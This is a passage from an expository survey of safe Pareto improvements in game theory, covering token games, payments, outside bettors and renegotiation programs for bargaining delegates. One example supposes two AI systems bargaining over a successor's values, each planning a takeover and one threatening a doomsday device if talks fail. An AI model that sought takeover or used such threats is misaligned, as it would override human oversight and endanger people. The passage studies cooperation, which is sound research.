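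Oesterheld and Conitzer identify a condition under which step-by-step reasoning misses nothing. Constraints are *max-closed* if one can rank the outcomes within each game so that, whenever a constraint allows two pairs of outcomes, it also allows the pair made up of the higher-ranked outcome from each game. This ranking does not represent anyone's preferences. Both assumptions used for the Demand Game satisfy the condition. So does the assumption that players reach an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, though Oesterheld and Conitzer find this assumption questionable when there are several such equilibria. The condition also holds for the assumption that players who choose an action in certain simple coordination games will choose it again if changes to the payoffs only make it more attractive. Given these assumptions and a list of games, a computer can quickly find all safe improvements.

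This doesn't contradict the earlier result, where the difficulty comes from the huge number of substitute games available to a principal who may restrict actions and rewrite goals at will. The 2025 paper even strengthens the earlier theorem, extending it from SPIs that can be derived by particular rules of inference to every SPI that follows from the two assumptions by any valid reasoning.

A fast search for SPIs doesn't help if the game has none. The Demand Game has an SPI because it contains harmless actions that the delegates would never choose on their own. Chicken with only Dare and Swerve has no such actions. Swapping the two names for both drivers would turn each crash into a pair of swerves, but also each pair of swerves into a crash. Principals in that position need some other harmless way for their delegates to clash, such as moves that have no meaning until the parties agree on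 a meaning.

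## The case for binding side agreements that leave delegates' goals alone

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, construct such a clash using a *token game*. Each side writes a move that has no meaning in itself on a slip of paper, and both reveal their slips at the same time. The parties have bound themselves beforehand to take particular real actions for each possible result. The delegates keep their principals' goals, and they care how the token game ends only because it determines what the parties must do afterwards.

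### A dispute over a seaway

Melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Part of it lies in each country's established territory, and most of the rest was unclaimed. Each country can claim the full seaway (F) or only the disputed part (P), and can do so with its navy (N) or by a diplomatic announcement (A):

| | FA | FN | PA | PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FA** (full, announcement) | 2, 2 | −1, 8 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
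| **FN** (full, navy) | 8, −1 | −50, −50 | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| **PA** (partial, announcement) | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **PN** (partial, navy) | 10, −10 | 10, −10 | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If one country claims the other's territory while the other claims only the disputed part, the first provokes international outrage and gets −10. PA therefore strictly dominates both full claims, and competent delegates will consider only the bottom right quarter. That quarter is a game of Chicken in which the navy option corresponds to Dare.

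Suppose each government expects to send its navy, see the other back down and collect 5. No outcome or lottery over outcomes gives both countries more than 3.5, so no single agreement will satisfy both. They can still agree to let a token game decide, with a slip for each of the two serious options:

| First country's slip | Second country's slip | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the agreement |
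|---|---|---|---|
| Token PA | Token PA | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Token PA | Token PN | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Token PN | Token PA | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Token PN | Token PN | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff *v* from the bottom right quarter has become 0.6*v* + 2. The winner's 5 stays at 5, the loser's 0 rises to 2, and the −10 for war rises to −4. The two games differ only by this rescaling, so we can apply the assumption that delegates play isomorphic games the same way. A delegate that would have sent the navy writes "Token PN", and each country does at least as well as it would by default.

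The countries produce these payoffs by drawing lots over real actions. If the first writes Token PN and the second Token PA, both must claim the full seaway. With probability ⅔ the first country brings its navy and the second only makes an announcement, and with probability ⅓ they swap roles. The first country's average is ⅔ × 8 − ⅓ × 1 = 5, and the second's is ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 8 = 2. The countries can gain because control of the whole seaway is worth 7 to them together, whereas control of the disputed part is worth 5. If both write Token PN, a coin toss decides between joint control and a real war, so war follows only half of the clashes that would have caused one by default.

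With these lotteries, the agreement is "safe" only in a weaker sense. By default, the country that prevails gets 5 for certain, but under the agreement it gets 5 only on average, with a one-in-three chance of ending up at −1. This makes no difference if the payoffs correctly describe how the country values gambles, as game theory assumes, but a government might find the result hard to defend at home. In the workshop version of *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) weigh this drawback against using a *pure* token game, in which each token result leads to one fixed real outcome. Pure token games deliver their payoffs exactly but allow far fewer improvements.

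Oesterheld and Conitzer had already considered token games, but they let principals give their delegates any goals over the token results. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, a token result is worth exactly as much as the real lottery that follows it, so a principal, or a delegate with the principal's own preferences, can play the game.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

A commitment is *ex post verifiable* if the other players, or an outside observer, can tell from what happens in the game whether a party has kept it. A promise to send no warships meets this condition, but a promise that one's negotiator will dread an unarmed quarrel as if it were a war doesn't, because observers can't tell what the negotiator dreads by watching it. To trust a promise about a delegate's goals, the other side has to see how the delegate makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this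 is sometimes possible, but not when the decisions are made in the minds of people with a stake in the result. They add that almost any kind of outside enforcement requires ex post verifiability. A court needs proof of a breach before it can punish one, and a breach harms a party's reputation only if others notice it.

In a token game, observers must be able to check that neither side saw the other's move before choosing its own and that neither side rigged the lottery. Slips of paper meet the first requirement, as do cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed digital envelopes. For the lottery, each side can submit a sealed string of zeros and ones. The parties then combine the strings by writing 1 in each position where they differ and 0 where they agree. If at least one side chose its string at random, the combined string is random too. Everyone sees the same draw and knows what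 each party must do.

Because the check comes after the act, the penalty for a breach has to exceed the gain from it, which can be large. In the seaway dispute, the lottery may oblige a country to announce a full claim while the other's navy occupies the whole seaway, for a payoff of −1. If it broke its promise and claimed only the disputed part, the other country would face the outrage alone and it would get 10. The penalty must therefore exceed 11, more than twice the original prize of 5. Breaking the promise is tempting because the agreement calls for actions that competent delegates would never choose on their own.

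*Disarmament*, a promise not to take certain actions, is simpler still. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, Alice and Bob negotiate a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice, a lawyer, can also hide loopholes in the text, and Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage but makes the contract less flexible. By default, Alice adds loopholes whatever Bob does, so he insists on a simple contract. If Alice promises their whole social circle that she will add none, Bob can accept a complicated contract. Both payoffs then rise by exactly 1 for every combination of demands, so the contest over demands is unchanged. However, the published payoffs leave Bob indifferent between the two kinds of contract once the loopholes are gone, so the argument works only if he values flexibility at least slightly.

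Disarmament often changes the contest that remains, as it would have in the robots' game if the first robot had only promised not to steal. Checking whether a given disarmament is an SPI is as hard as the *graph isomorphism problem*, deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. No known algorithm solves every case of that problem in polynomial time, though computer scientists generally don't think it is NP-complete, meaning among the hardest problems in the class NP. Finding a disarmament that works is NP-complete, even with two players when only one may disarm.

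A player can make a third kind of promise if it can credibly show what it would have done by default. For example, if everyone knows that both drivers in Chicken intend to follow the recommendations of a forthcoming paper, the drivers can agree to do so unless that leads to a crash, in which case both will swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this *default remapping*. When all players can take part, an SPI exists whenever at least one possible default outcome can be Pareto-improved, and nobody has to assume that delegates play similar games alike. They acknowledge that credibly revealing one's default is a strong requirement. The default must also be fixed independently of the agreement, because a driver who knows that both will swerve instead of crashing always does better to dare.

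When only one principal can commit, that principal can also use default remapping instead of giving its delegate new goals. For example, the first robot's principal could promise that the robot will not steal and will choose whichever project it would have chosen if it were going to steal. Deciding whether a game allows such a unilateral promise is NP-hard.

### Which disputes a token game can improve

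Some disputes, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, don't need a token game, because the principals can agree on one outcome. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call an improvement *simple* if every possible outcome under it is at least as good for every player as every possible outcome by default. A simple improvement requires only the assumption about dominated actions.

In the remaining cases, the token game must reproduce the structure of the original. Each player's original payoff *v* must become *mv* + *b*, where *m* is positive, and no payoff may fall. If no lottery can improve an outcome for one player without hurting the other, that outcome's payoffs must stay the same. If the delegates might reach two such outcomes with different payoffs, each player's formula must leave two different numbers unchanged. Only the formula that leaves every payoff unchanged can do this, so no SPI exists.

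If there is no such outcome among those the delegates might reach, a two-player game always has an SPI of this kind. If there is exactly one, the result depends on where it lies in each player's range of payoffs. If it falls strictly between a player's lowest and highest payoffs, that player's payoffs cannot change, since any other line relating old payoffs to new ones through that fixed point would lower the payoffs on one side of it. The other player may still gain, but only if lotteries over real actions can raise its payoff in every other outcome without changing its opponent's. If the outcome falls strictly between the lowest and highest payoffs for both players, neither can gain.

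The running example, Chicken, fails this test because three of its four outcomes cannot be improved for one driver without hurting the other. The seaway dispute passes because, with the full claims, every outcome the delegates would reach by default can be improved for one side without hurting the other.

Computers can search for these token games much faster than for new goals. A token game only needs the right payoffs, which any suitable lotteries can produce, so the computer doesn't have to try different matchings of actions. The unknowns are *m* and *b* for each player and the probabilities in the lotteries, and all the conditions on them are linear. The search is therefore a *linear program*, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. The same method can look for the SPI with the highest average total payoff under given beliefs about default play.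 Sometimes there is no best SPI, because improvements may keep growing as *m* approaches 0. But *m* cannot be 0, because the player would then no longer care how the token game ended, and its delegate would have no reason to play as before.

Pure token games are computationally harder. A fast method exists for any fixed number of players, but its running time grows quickly as that number rises. The underlying problem becomes NP-complete when the game's description is more compact than a full payoff table.

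### Burning and paying

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the parties promise more than actions in the original game. Chicken with Concede illustrates what each addition achieves, because an agreement can use Concede, which gives the column player 0 and its opponent 8, even though competent delegates ignore it.

Without further powers, a token game can't improve this game. When the row player swerves and the column player dares, their payoffs of 1 and 5 must stay the same, because 5 is the most the column player can get, and the row player can't get more than 1 when the column player gets 5. For the row player, 1 lies between its payoffs of −9 for a crash and 5 for winning, so none of its payoffs can change. A token crash must therefore still give it −9. Only a real crash does that, and it gives the column player −9 too,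 so the column player's lowest and highest payoffs are also fixed.

*Burning utility* means destroying something one values. If the parties can bind themselves to do this, both can swerve after a token crash and get 3 each. The row player then destroys 12 and ends at −9, while the column player destroys 8 and ends at −5. With suitable lotteries for the other results, the column player's 1 rises to about 2.1 and its 3 to about 3.6. The row player neither gains nor loses. It promises to destroy 12 because its delegate would otherwise have less to lose from a crash and would dare more often.

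In two-player games, token games with burning can help in two situations. In the first, every outcome the delegates might reach leaves room for a Pareto improvement. In the second, exactly one of those outcomes does not, and it gives some player its best possible default payoff, as (Swerve, Dare) does for the column player. The benefit of burning is modest because it can never help both players in a two-player game that has no SPI without it.

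Payments are more useful. If the parties can transfer utility to each other, they can agree to this token game:

| | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Token Dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Token Swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each original payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5. In the cell where the row player wins, this changes the payoffs from 5 and 1 to 5 and 3. To produce these, the row player dares in the real game and the column player concedes, for payoffs of 8 and 0, and the row player then pays the column player 3. For a token crash, the rule changes each player's payoff from −9 to −2. To produce this, the parties hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, which gives each an average of (5 × −9 + 7 × 3)/12 = −2.

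The game is still Chicken, and in the symmetric equilibrium each side again dares with probability 1/6. Each player's average payoff rises from 2⅔ to 3⅚. When the players don't clash, their payoffs now total 8, the most the game allows.

With payments, an SPI exists if every outcome the delegates might reach has a total payoff below the largest available in the game. If some of those outcomes reach the largest total, some player must get the same payoff in all the outcomes that reach it. That payoff must be the player's highest or lowest possible default payoff, and the player must have some other payoff to improve.

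Payments can therefore help even when competent delegates would consider every action. Take ordinary Chicken, without Concede, but let the row player get 6 instead of 5 when it prevails. That outcome is now the only one with the largest total payoff, 7, and it is the row player's favourite. Each of the row player's payoffs *v* can become 0.8*v* + 1.2, which leaves 6 unchanged and raises −9 to −6, 1 to 2 and 3 to 3.6. The column player's payoffs stay the same. With the original, symmetric payoffs, three outcomes tie for the largest total, 6, and each player's payoff differs among them, so payments don't help.

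The mathematics assumes that players can transfer utility to each other without loss, at a constant rate and in any amount. It also treats the two players' payoffs as measured in comparable units. Normally one can multiply one player's payoffs by ten without changing the game, but a total of 8 makes sense only if a unit that one player gives up is worth a unit to the other. These assumptions may come close to holding for two companies that argue over money, but not for two countries whose main loss in a war would be the lives of their citizens.

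### Selling the risk of a crash

The principals can still improve on symmetric Chicken if they can deal with a person or firm outside the dispute, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call an *outside bettor*. The principals agree that both will actually swerve, whatever the token result, which gives them 3 each. They then make payments so that each ends up with what the token result would have brought in the original game. If the row player wins the token game, the column player pays it 2, which leaves the row player with 5 and the column player with 1. After a token crash, each must end up with −9, so each pays 12 to the outside bettor.

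The principals can't keep those 24 units for themselves or give them to a cause they care about. If they did, a token crash would hurt them less than a real one, and their delegates would have less reason to swerve. Before the token game starts, however, they can sell a *security*, a contract that pays its holder 24 after a token crash and nothing otherwise, and split the price equally. They gain the same amount whatever happens next, so the sale doesn't affect the choice between daring and swerving.

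Suppose the bettor expects the symmetric equilibrium, in which each side dares with probability 1/6. The security is then worth 24 × (1/6)² = 2/3. The principals' default expected payoff in this equilibrium is 2⅔ each, or 16/3 jointly. If the bettor pays the full 2/3, the joint payoff rises to 6, the most this game allows.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this works in general. If a bettor pays the security's full expected value, the principals' expected total, by the bettor's probabilities, equals the largest total in the game. Any smaller positive price still gives an SPI. The holder owes nothing after the purchase, so even a cautious bettor should offer something for the security unless certain that it will never pay. If some bettor thinks that every outcome left after removing dominated actions is possible, an SPI is unavailable only if all those outcomes have the same total and no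 other outcome has a larger one.

This result covers nearly every game, but it doesn't establish how much the principals gain. The principals don't need to know how likely a crash is, but the price of the security depends on how likely the bettor thinks it is. A bettor who puts the probability at one in a thousand will pay at most 0.024. The scheme isn't safe for the bettor, who is taking an ordinary gamble. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compare it to insurance in reverse, since the principals receive a fixed sum in advance and pay out if things go badly. They don't consider the bettor's gamble a problem, because outsiders have no stake in the dispute and no reason to pretend to be confident.

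The sale must not affect how the delegates play, which requires three further assumptions. Before the sale, the principals must not commit to anything except the token game, because they could otherwise raise the price by promising to play in ways that make a clash more likely. The bettor must have no influence over the delegates, because the bettor profits from a clash. The principals must also not infer anything about each other from the price, which would reveal how likely an informed outsider thinks a clash is. An escrow agent can prevent this by keeping the price secret until the token game is over.

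The scheme also requires that each principal can pay 12 after a clash and can be made to do so. A bettor must also consider that the principals may settle after the sale, which would spare them the payment and make the security worthless. If nobody will price the security, two separate pairs of disputants can swap theirs, so that each pair receives whatever the other pays out. Nobody then needs to estimate a probability, but each pair now gains only if the other clashes.

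### How often random games allow an SPI

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, or 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For each method, a computer checked whether an SPI existed and found the one with the largest gain in total payoff. They calculated this gain as if the delegates were equally likely to reach each outcome that remained after the removal of dominated actions. The figures below combine all sizes:

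| Method | Games with an SPI | Mean gain in total payoff | Games with an SPI, stronger dominance assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0.044 | 10.0% |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 13.8% |
| New goals for delegates | 6.4% | 0.042 | 8.5% |
| New goals, with copies of actions | 7.4% | 0.048 | 9.5% |
| New goals, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 18.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 13.5% |
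| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 16.4% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 51.6% |

"New goals" is Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method. In the variant with copies, the principals may duplicate an action, so a delegate can treat the two copies as different actions.

Of the schemes tested, token games with payments yield an SPI in by far the most games. Token games without payments add little to a simple agreement on one outcome, raising the share of games with an SPI from 7.5 to 9 per cent. The results were similar when Sauerberg and Oesterheld drew the payoffs from a normal distribution. They left the bettor scheme out of the experiment because the theory already shows that it almost always yields an SPI.

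Token games with payments achieved SPIs in 46.3 per cent of games, but 71 per cent of those SPIs help only one player. Both players can gain in only 13.3 per cent of games, barely more than the 12.1 per cent for new goals with payments. The player that gains can't safely share the benefit through a fixed gift, because it gains nothing in the outcomes that already had the largest total, so a gift would leave it worse off there. The other player has no reason to refuse such an agreement, but also no reason to go to the trouble of making one.

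The last column shows the effect of also assuming that delegates never choose an action that is worse on average than a random mixture of other actions. This can be true of an action even if no single alternative always beats it. For example, an action that always pays 1 is worse than a coin toss between two actions if one pays 3 against the opponent's first move and 0 against the second, and the other does the reverse. The coin toss pays 1.5 on average against either move. Ruling out actions that are worse than a mixture makes the games smaller, and more of them allow an SPI. Sauerberg and Oesterheld report a relative increase of 11.3 to 53.4 per cent, depending on the method, although their detailed results give 54.1 per cent for token games with burning. The relative increase is smallest for token games with payments, which can work even when no action is dominated.

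Random games are useful for comparing methods, but they are poor evidence of how many real disputes have an SPI. Their payoffs are independent, so they lack the structure of a war or a strike, where one outcome is terrible for both sides and each side can get more only if the other gives way. Larger random games are also less likely to contain dominated actions, which is one reason Sauerberg and Oesterheld stopped at 9×9, but nothing suggests that the same is true of larger real disputes.

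The gains also depend on the assumption that all remaining outcomes are equally likely. Under that assumption, the players in Chicken with Concede would crash one time in four, and the token game with payments would add 5 to their total. In the symmetric equilibrium, they crash one time in 36, and the same token game adds only 2⅓.

Whether a dispute has a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) depends on which options the analyst includes in the payoff table. In Chicken with Concede, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's token game with payments helps both drivers, although no competent delegate would ever concede. If the analyst omits Concede because nobody would use it, payments no longer help either driver.

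## The case for renegotiating after bargaining has failed

Most of the schemes described so far require the principals to agree on something before their delegates start to bargain, and suit principals who can't say how likely a clash is. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider principals who have beliefs about how likely a clash is and choose the instruction with the highest expected payoff. They argue that each such principal would independently choose a delegate that bargains as it otherwise would, but proposes a less harmful outcome if bargaining fails.

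### How two reasonable programs can clash

The argument is set in a *program game*, a general version of Tennenholtz's setting, where the principals simultaneously submit programs that read each other before acting. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that every program finishes running against every other. They also treat actions as continuous, which joint lotteries make possible, so an "outcome" below can be a lottery over the cells of the payoff table. They explain the theory for two players and prove it for any number.

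The principals need not be in a Nash equilibrium. In a *subjective equilibrium*, each principal's program is the best one given that principal's beliefs about the other's program, but the beliefs may be wrong. For example, two AI assistants have to arrange a meeting for their principals, who will meet only if both assistants pick the same slot:

| What the assistants pick | First principal's payoff | Second principal's payoff |
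|---|---|---|
| Both pick Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the first principal thinks the other has probably submitted a program that insists on Slot 2 but gives way if the opposing program is "always Slot 1". The first principal's best reply is to submit "always Slot 1". If the second principal believes the same about the first, with the slots swapped, it submits "always Slot 2", and the meeting never happens. The programs can read each other, but this doesn't help because neither uses what it reads.

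In this setting, DiGiovanni and colleagues define an SPI as a rule *f* that turns each principal's program into another one. If **p** is the pair of original programs and Uᵢ is the resulting payoff to principal *i*, the rule must satisfy

Uᵢ(f(**p**)) ≥ Uᵢ(**p**)

for every principal and every possible pair of programs, and somebody must gain for at least one pair. Oesterheld and Conitzer compared two games played by the same delegates, whereas this definition compares two ways of playing the same game. DiGiovanni treats the older definition as almost a special case, in which a "program" consists of the true game plus whatever method the delegates use to play games. The broader version also covers instructions that leave the delegates' goals alone.

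### A program that tries again

A *renegotiation program* contains a *default program*, which is the one its principal would otherwise have submitted, and a *renegotiation function*. The function assigns a replacement to every outcome of the game. The replacement must be at least as good for both principals as the original, and for some outcome it must be better for somebody. In plain words, the program runs as follows:

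```
1  if the other program is also a renegotiation program:
2      work out what the two default programs would do against each other
3      if both renegotiation functions give the same replacement for that outcome:
4          play this side's part of the replacement
5      otherwise:
6          play this side's part of the default outcome
7  otherwise:
8      run the default program against the other program
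```

DiGiovanni illustrates this with two AI systems, A and B, negotiating over which values to give a successor. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. A's default program demands a 50 per cent share for its own values, whatever B does. B's default program demands 80 per cent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. Both systems wrap these defaults in renegotiation programs that specify the same replacement for the doomsday outcome, in which each side attempts a takeover without the device.

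At line 1, each program confirms that the other can renegotiate. At line 2, each computes that the demands total 130 per cent, so B would trigger the device. The replacements match at line 3, and at line 4 both sides attempt their takeovers without the device, which is still a conflict but a far less destructive one. If A had instead specified an even split as its replacement, the programs would have gone to line 6 and B would have triggered the device. B would also have triggered it, through line 8, if B had submitted only its default program.

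A's program demands 50 per cent and B's demands 80 per cent on every path through the algorithm. Neither side demands more in response to the other's willingness to renegotiate, and neither gives up anything it could have won by default. If the original demands had been compatible, the two sides could have kept that agreement. Wrapping both defaults in programs with the same renegotiation function is therefore an SPI, regardless of the defaults or the replacements the function contains.

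### Why a principal would choose to renegotiate

An SPI benefits the principals if they all adopt it, but each principal chooses its program alone and might fear that a willingness to renegotiate will weaken its position. To address this fear, DiGiovanni and colleagues take any program the principal might submit, wrap it in a renegotiation program, and check the wrapped version against every kind of program it could meet.

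If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the wrapped program does exactly what the unwrapped one would have done. If the other program renegotiates but names a different replacement, both sides fall back on their defaults. If the replacements match, the principal does at least as well as before. Wrapping the program therefore never lowers the principal's payoff, so the principal can decide to wrap it without knowing how likely each case is.

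In the first two cases, this reasoning requires that the other side doesn't treat a program worse for being wrapped. DiGiovanni and colleagues explicitly require players to be "certain that renegotiation won't be punished". They think punishment would be odd, because a wrapped program treats a counterpart that punishes renegotiation just as the default program inside it would. They also assume that a principal who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

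The result is limited because it doesn't establish which replacement anyone will name. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two parties who would both rather hold a lottery for a territory than fight over it. One accepts only a lottery that matches each side's chance of winning the war, and the other accepts only even odds. Although both are willing to renegotiate, they go to war because they disagree about which SPI to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*.

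### Proposing many fallbacks at once

The parties are more likely to agree on a replacement if each names a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. In the second algorithm of DiGiovanni and colleagues, the two programs again work out what outcome their defaults would produce. Each then announces a set of outcomes that it would accept and that are at least as good for both sides as the default outcome. If the sets overlap, a *selection function*, a rule fixed in advance, picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for one side without being worse for the other. If the sets don't overlap, the default outcome stands.

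Suppose both default programs in Chicken dare, which would cause a crash worth −9 to each driver. The row driver wants the outcome (5, 1), which gives it 5 and the column driver 1. It announces this outcome and every other improvement on the crash that gives the column driver at most 1. If an equally stubborn column driver accepts only improvements that give the row driver at most 1, the best outcome both accept is (1, 1). If the column driver also accepts (5, 1), the row driver gets its 5. Naming a set therefore protects the row driver against a stubborn opponent and still lets it get its best result against a soft one.

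The payoffs (1, 1) don't appear in the Chicken table, but a lottery can produce them on average. If both drivers swerve with probability 5/6 and really crash with probability 1/6, each gets an average of (5 × 3 − 9)/6 = 1. Any lottery worth 1 to each driver has the same one-in-six chance of a crash, because the two payoffs in every other cell add up to 6. If the drivers can bind themselves to destroy something they value, they can both swerve and then each destroy something worth 2, leaving each with 1.

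A driver shouldn't add (1, 1) to its set against every opponent. Suppose the two sets would otherwise overlap only on a lottery worth 3 to the row driver and 0 to the column driver. If both sets also contain (1, 1), the selection function may pick that instead, leaving the row driver 2 worse off. The algorithm therefore lets each side's set depend on the other side's rule for choosing its own set. The row driver can then add (1, 1) only against opponents with whom it would otherwise crash.

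DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the selection function doesn't bring the bargaining problem back, because the choice of rule gives neither driver an advantage. They prove that the players can reproduce under any rule whatever they could have reached under another. For example, a driver who dislikes a rule because it seems to favour the other driver can narrow its set until the overlap contains only the outcome it would have reached under a different rule. The players still have to settle on one rule, but they mainly want to agree on the same one, as when people choose a shared programming language.

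### The floor under a failed negotiation

How good an outcome can the principals count on? An outcome is *efficient* if no other outcome improves on it for one party without hurting another. The *Pareto meet minimum* gives each principal the lowest payoff that it receives in any efficient outcome:

floorᵢ = the minimum of uᵢ(a) over all efficient outcomes a

In Chicken, the efficient outcomes are (5, 1), (3, 3), (1, 5) and lotteries among them. Each driver's lowest payoff in these outcomes is 1, so the floor is (1, 1). A driver gets 1 by fully surrendering, that is, by swerving while the other dares.

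To reach the floor, each side adds certain outcomes to its set. DiGiovanni and colleagues call these added outcomes the side's *Pareto meet projection*. They depend on the outcome that the two programs would otherwise have reached, including any renegotiation. Each added outcome gives the opponent exactly what it would otherwise have received, or the opponent's floor if that is higher. It gives the side itself at least what it would otherwise have received and at least its own floor. After a crash, the row driver therefore adds every outcome that gives the column driver 1 and itself between 1 and 5. The column driver does the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome both drivers add is (1, 1).

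The main theorem states that principals expect to lose nothing by adding these outcomes, and that if they all add them, each gets at least its floor. The proof again considers the different opponents a principal might meet. If the opponent accepts none of the added outcomes, the overlap stays the same. If the two sides would otherwise have failed to agree and the opponent accepts an added outcome, both do at least as well as before. If they would have agreed anyway, every added outcome in the overlap is at least as good for both as the one they would have reached. The selection function must then pick an outcome at least as good for both, a property that DiGiovanni and colleagues call *transitivity*.

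The proof assumes that principals believe two things. The first is that programs that never renegotiate respond to the second algorithm as they would to the default inside it. The second is that an opponent that does renegotiate responds to the added outcomes by, at most, adding some of them to its own set, and withdraws nothing from it.

The theorem also depends on how principals choose between equally good programs. By much the same argument, the row driver loses nothing by adding only its favourite outcome, (5, 1). If the column driver adds only (1, 5), their additions don't overlap and they may crash. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that principals who expect the same payoff from two sets will announce the larger one. This seems reasonable for a driver who isn't fully sure of its beliefs, since it might meet an opponent who would accept (1, 1) but not (5, 1).

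The floor is an older idea. According to Macé and colleagues, the economists Matthew Rabin and Vasco Santos showed that players who talk before a game are guaranteed this floor in equilibrium, provided they know each other's strategies exactly. Yudkowsky described a joint procedure that reaches it, but did not prove that each player would choose to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that each player would choose to take part even if its beliefs about the others are wrong.

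### Why the guarantee stops there

Principals can do better than the floor, but these assumptions don't guarantee it. If each driver is nearly certain that its favourite outcome will be accepted by the other, neither has a reason to offer more than its projection, and they end up at (1, 1).

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that further rounds of renegotiation need not help the drivers much, even though both would be better off at (3, 3) and even if they have to make some progress in every round. Suppose each driver expects that, by the last round, the other will probably accept an outcome just short of its own favourite. Each then makes the smallest concession it believes will secure that outcome, spread over the rounds. Every round brings a small gain, but the last one leaves them barely above (1, 1). For any number of rounds, some beliefs that satisfy the assumptions lead to a result arbitrarily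 close to the floor.

The value of the floor depends on how bad surrender is. Macé and colleagues apply the result to mutually assured destruction, where it rules out annihilation if both parties would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. This condition fails in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Demand Game. War gives each country −3, but a country that leaves its army at home can be invaded, which gives it −5 and the invader 5. No outcome gives either country more than 5, so invasion counts as efficient, and each country's floor is −5. War is better than that for both, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. If countries couldn't leave their armies at home, the worst efficient outcome for each would be backing down for a payoff of 0, and the floor would replace war's −3 with 0.

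### What a fallback does to the other side's demands

The argument for such a low fallback is that a better one could reward the other driver for refusing to swerve. Suppose the row driver dares and the column driver knows it. The column driver gets 1 by swerving. If the row driver had promised to replace any crash with (3, 3), the column driver would get 3 by daring, so it would do better to dare. If the fallback were worth only 1 to the column driver, it would gain nothing by daring instead of swerving. DiGiovanni summarises the intuition as a condition that there is no perverse incentive as long as the fallback is no better for the other agent than conceding everything.

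Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on the work, found a gap in this reasoning. The fallback makes holding out less risky for an opponent who isn't sure whether the other side will yield, even though it doesn't reward holding out against someone who never will. The second algorithm offers the fallback to anyone who uses a program of the same kind, however hard that program bargains.

For example, suppose that in Chicken both drivers dare by default, and the row driver is willing to replace the crash with (3, 3). The column driver can ask for (3, 3) and be sure of getting 3, or it can insist on (1, 5), which it thinks the row driver will accept with probability *p*. Without a fallback, insisting gives the column driver 5 if it succeeds and −9 if it fails, so insisting is better than asking for (3, 3) only if *p* is above 6/7. If the row driver adds a fallback of (1, 1), failure gives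 the column driver 1 instead of −9, and insisting is better whenever *p* is above 1/2. A column driver who puts *p* at 0.7 will therefore switch from asking for (3, 3) to insisting on (1, 5). The row driver then gets 1 whether or not it gives in, instead of the 3 it would have got without the fallback.

The theorem is still valid despite this objection, because it assumes that opponents won't respond in this way. But the objection makes this assumption hard to believe for the algorithm as published, and without that assumption a principal may have good reason not to offer the fallback.

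The proposed repair is to make the offer conditional. The row driver would offer (1, 1) only to an opponent that bargains no harder than it would have without the offer. A column driver who switched to insisting because of the fallback would lose it, so failure would again mean a crash, and the driver would again need *p* to be above 6/7 to justify insisting. A column driver who would have insisted anyway would still receive the fallback. DiGiovanni writes that this appears straightforward but still needs formal confirmation. For now, the guarantee of the floor depends on either this plausible conjecture or a doubtful assumption.

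### What the principals must know and believe

The conditional offer works only if the row driver's program can work out how the column driver's program would have responded to a different opponent. It can do this in a program game because it has the other program's full text. DiGiovanni considers this exact knowledge of counterfactual behaviour important to the whole framework, since a party without it might fear that others had raised their demands to exploit its offer. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the parties take part in the program game, that a program can tell from another's text whether it follows the required template, and that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. They expect the results to extend to private information if programs can disclose it conditionally. They mention smart contracts, and national climate bills whose terms depend on other countries' bills, as examples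 of how actors might come close to these conditions.

The principals must also commit simultaneously, or at least without seeing each other's programs. If one principal published its program first, it could refuse every fallback except its favourite, leaving the other to choose between that fallback and a crash. DiGiovanni reports that in unpublished work the core of the argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneity, but says this needs a more careful check. If the principals move in sequence, a willingness to renegotiate could also reveal private information to whoever moves next.

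Even simultaneous choices may not be independent enough. Macé and colleagues require each agent either to believe that its own choice is negligible evidence of what the others will choose or to ignore such evidence. Two copies of the same AI system would have difficulty meeting this requirement, since each could reasonably infer the other's choice from its own.

DiGiovanni credits Finnveden and James Faville with a further objection to the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation. The assumption is plausible if each party sets its demands after studying the other's program in detail. But a party that responds to every detail may be exploited by opponents who design those details to extract concessions, so it might prefer to look only at rough indicators, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all. A party that doesn't use SPIs could take their use as a sign that the other side will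 concede more, and raise its demands. Wrapping one's program to allow renegotiation would then leave one worse off against such opponents, even though no renegotiation takes place with them.

### Fighting a simulated war

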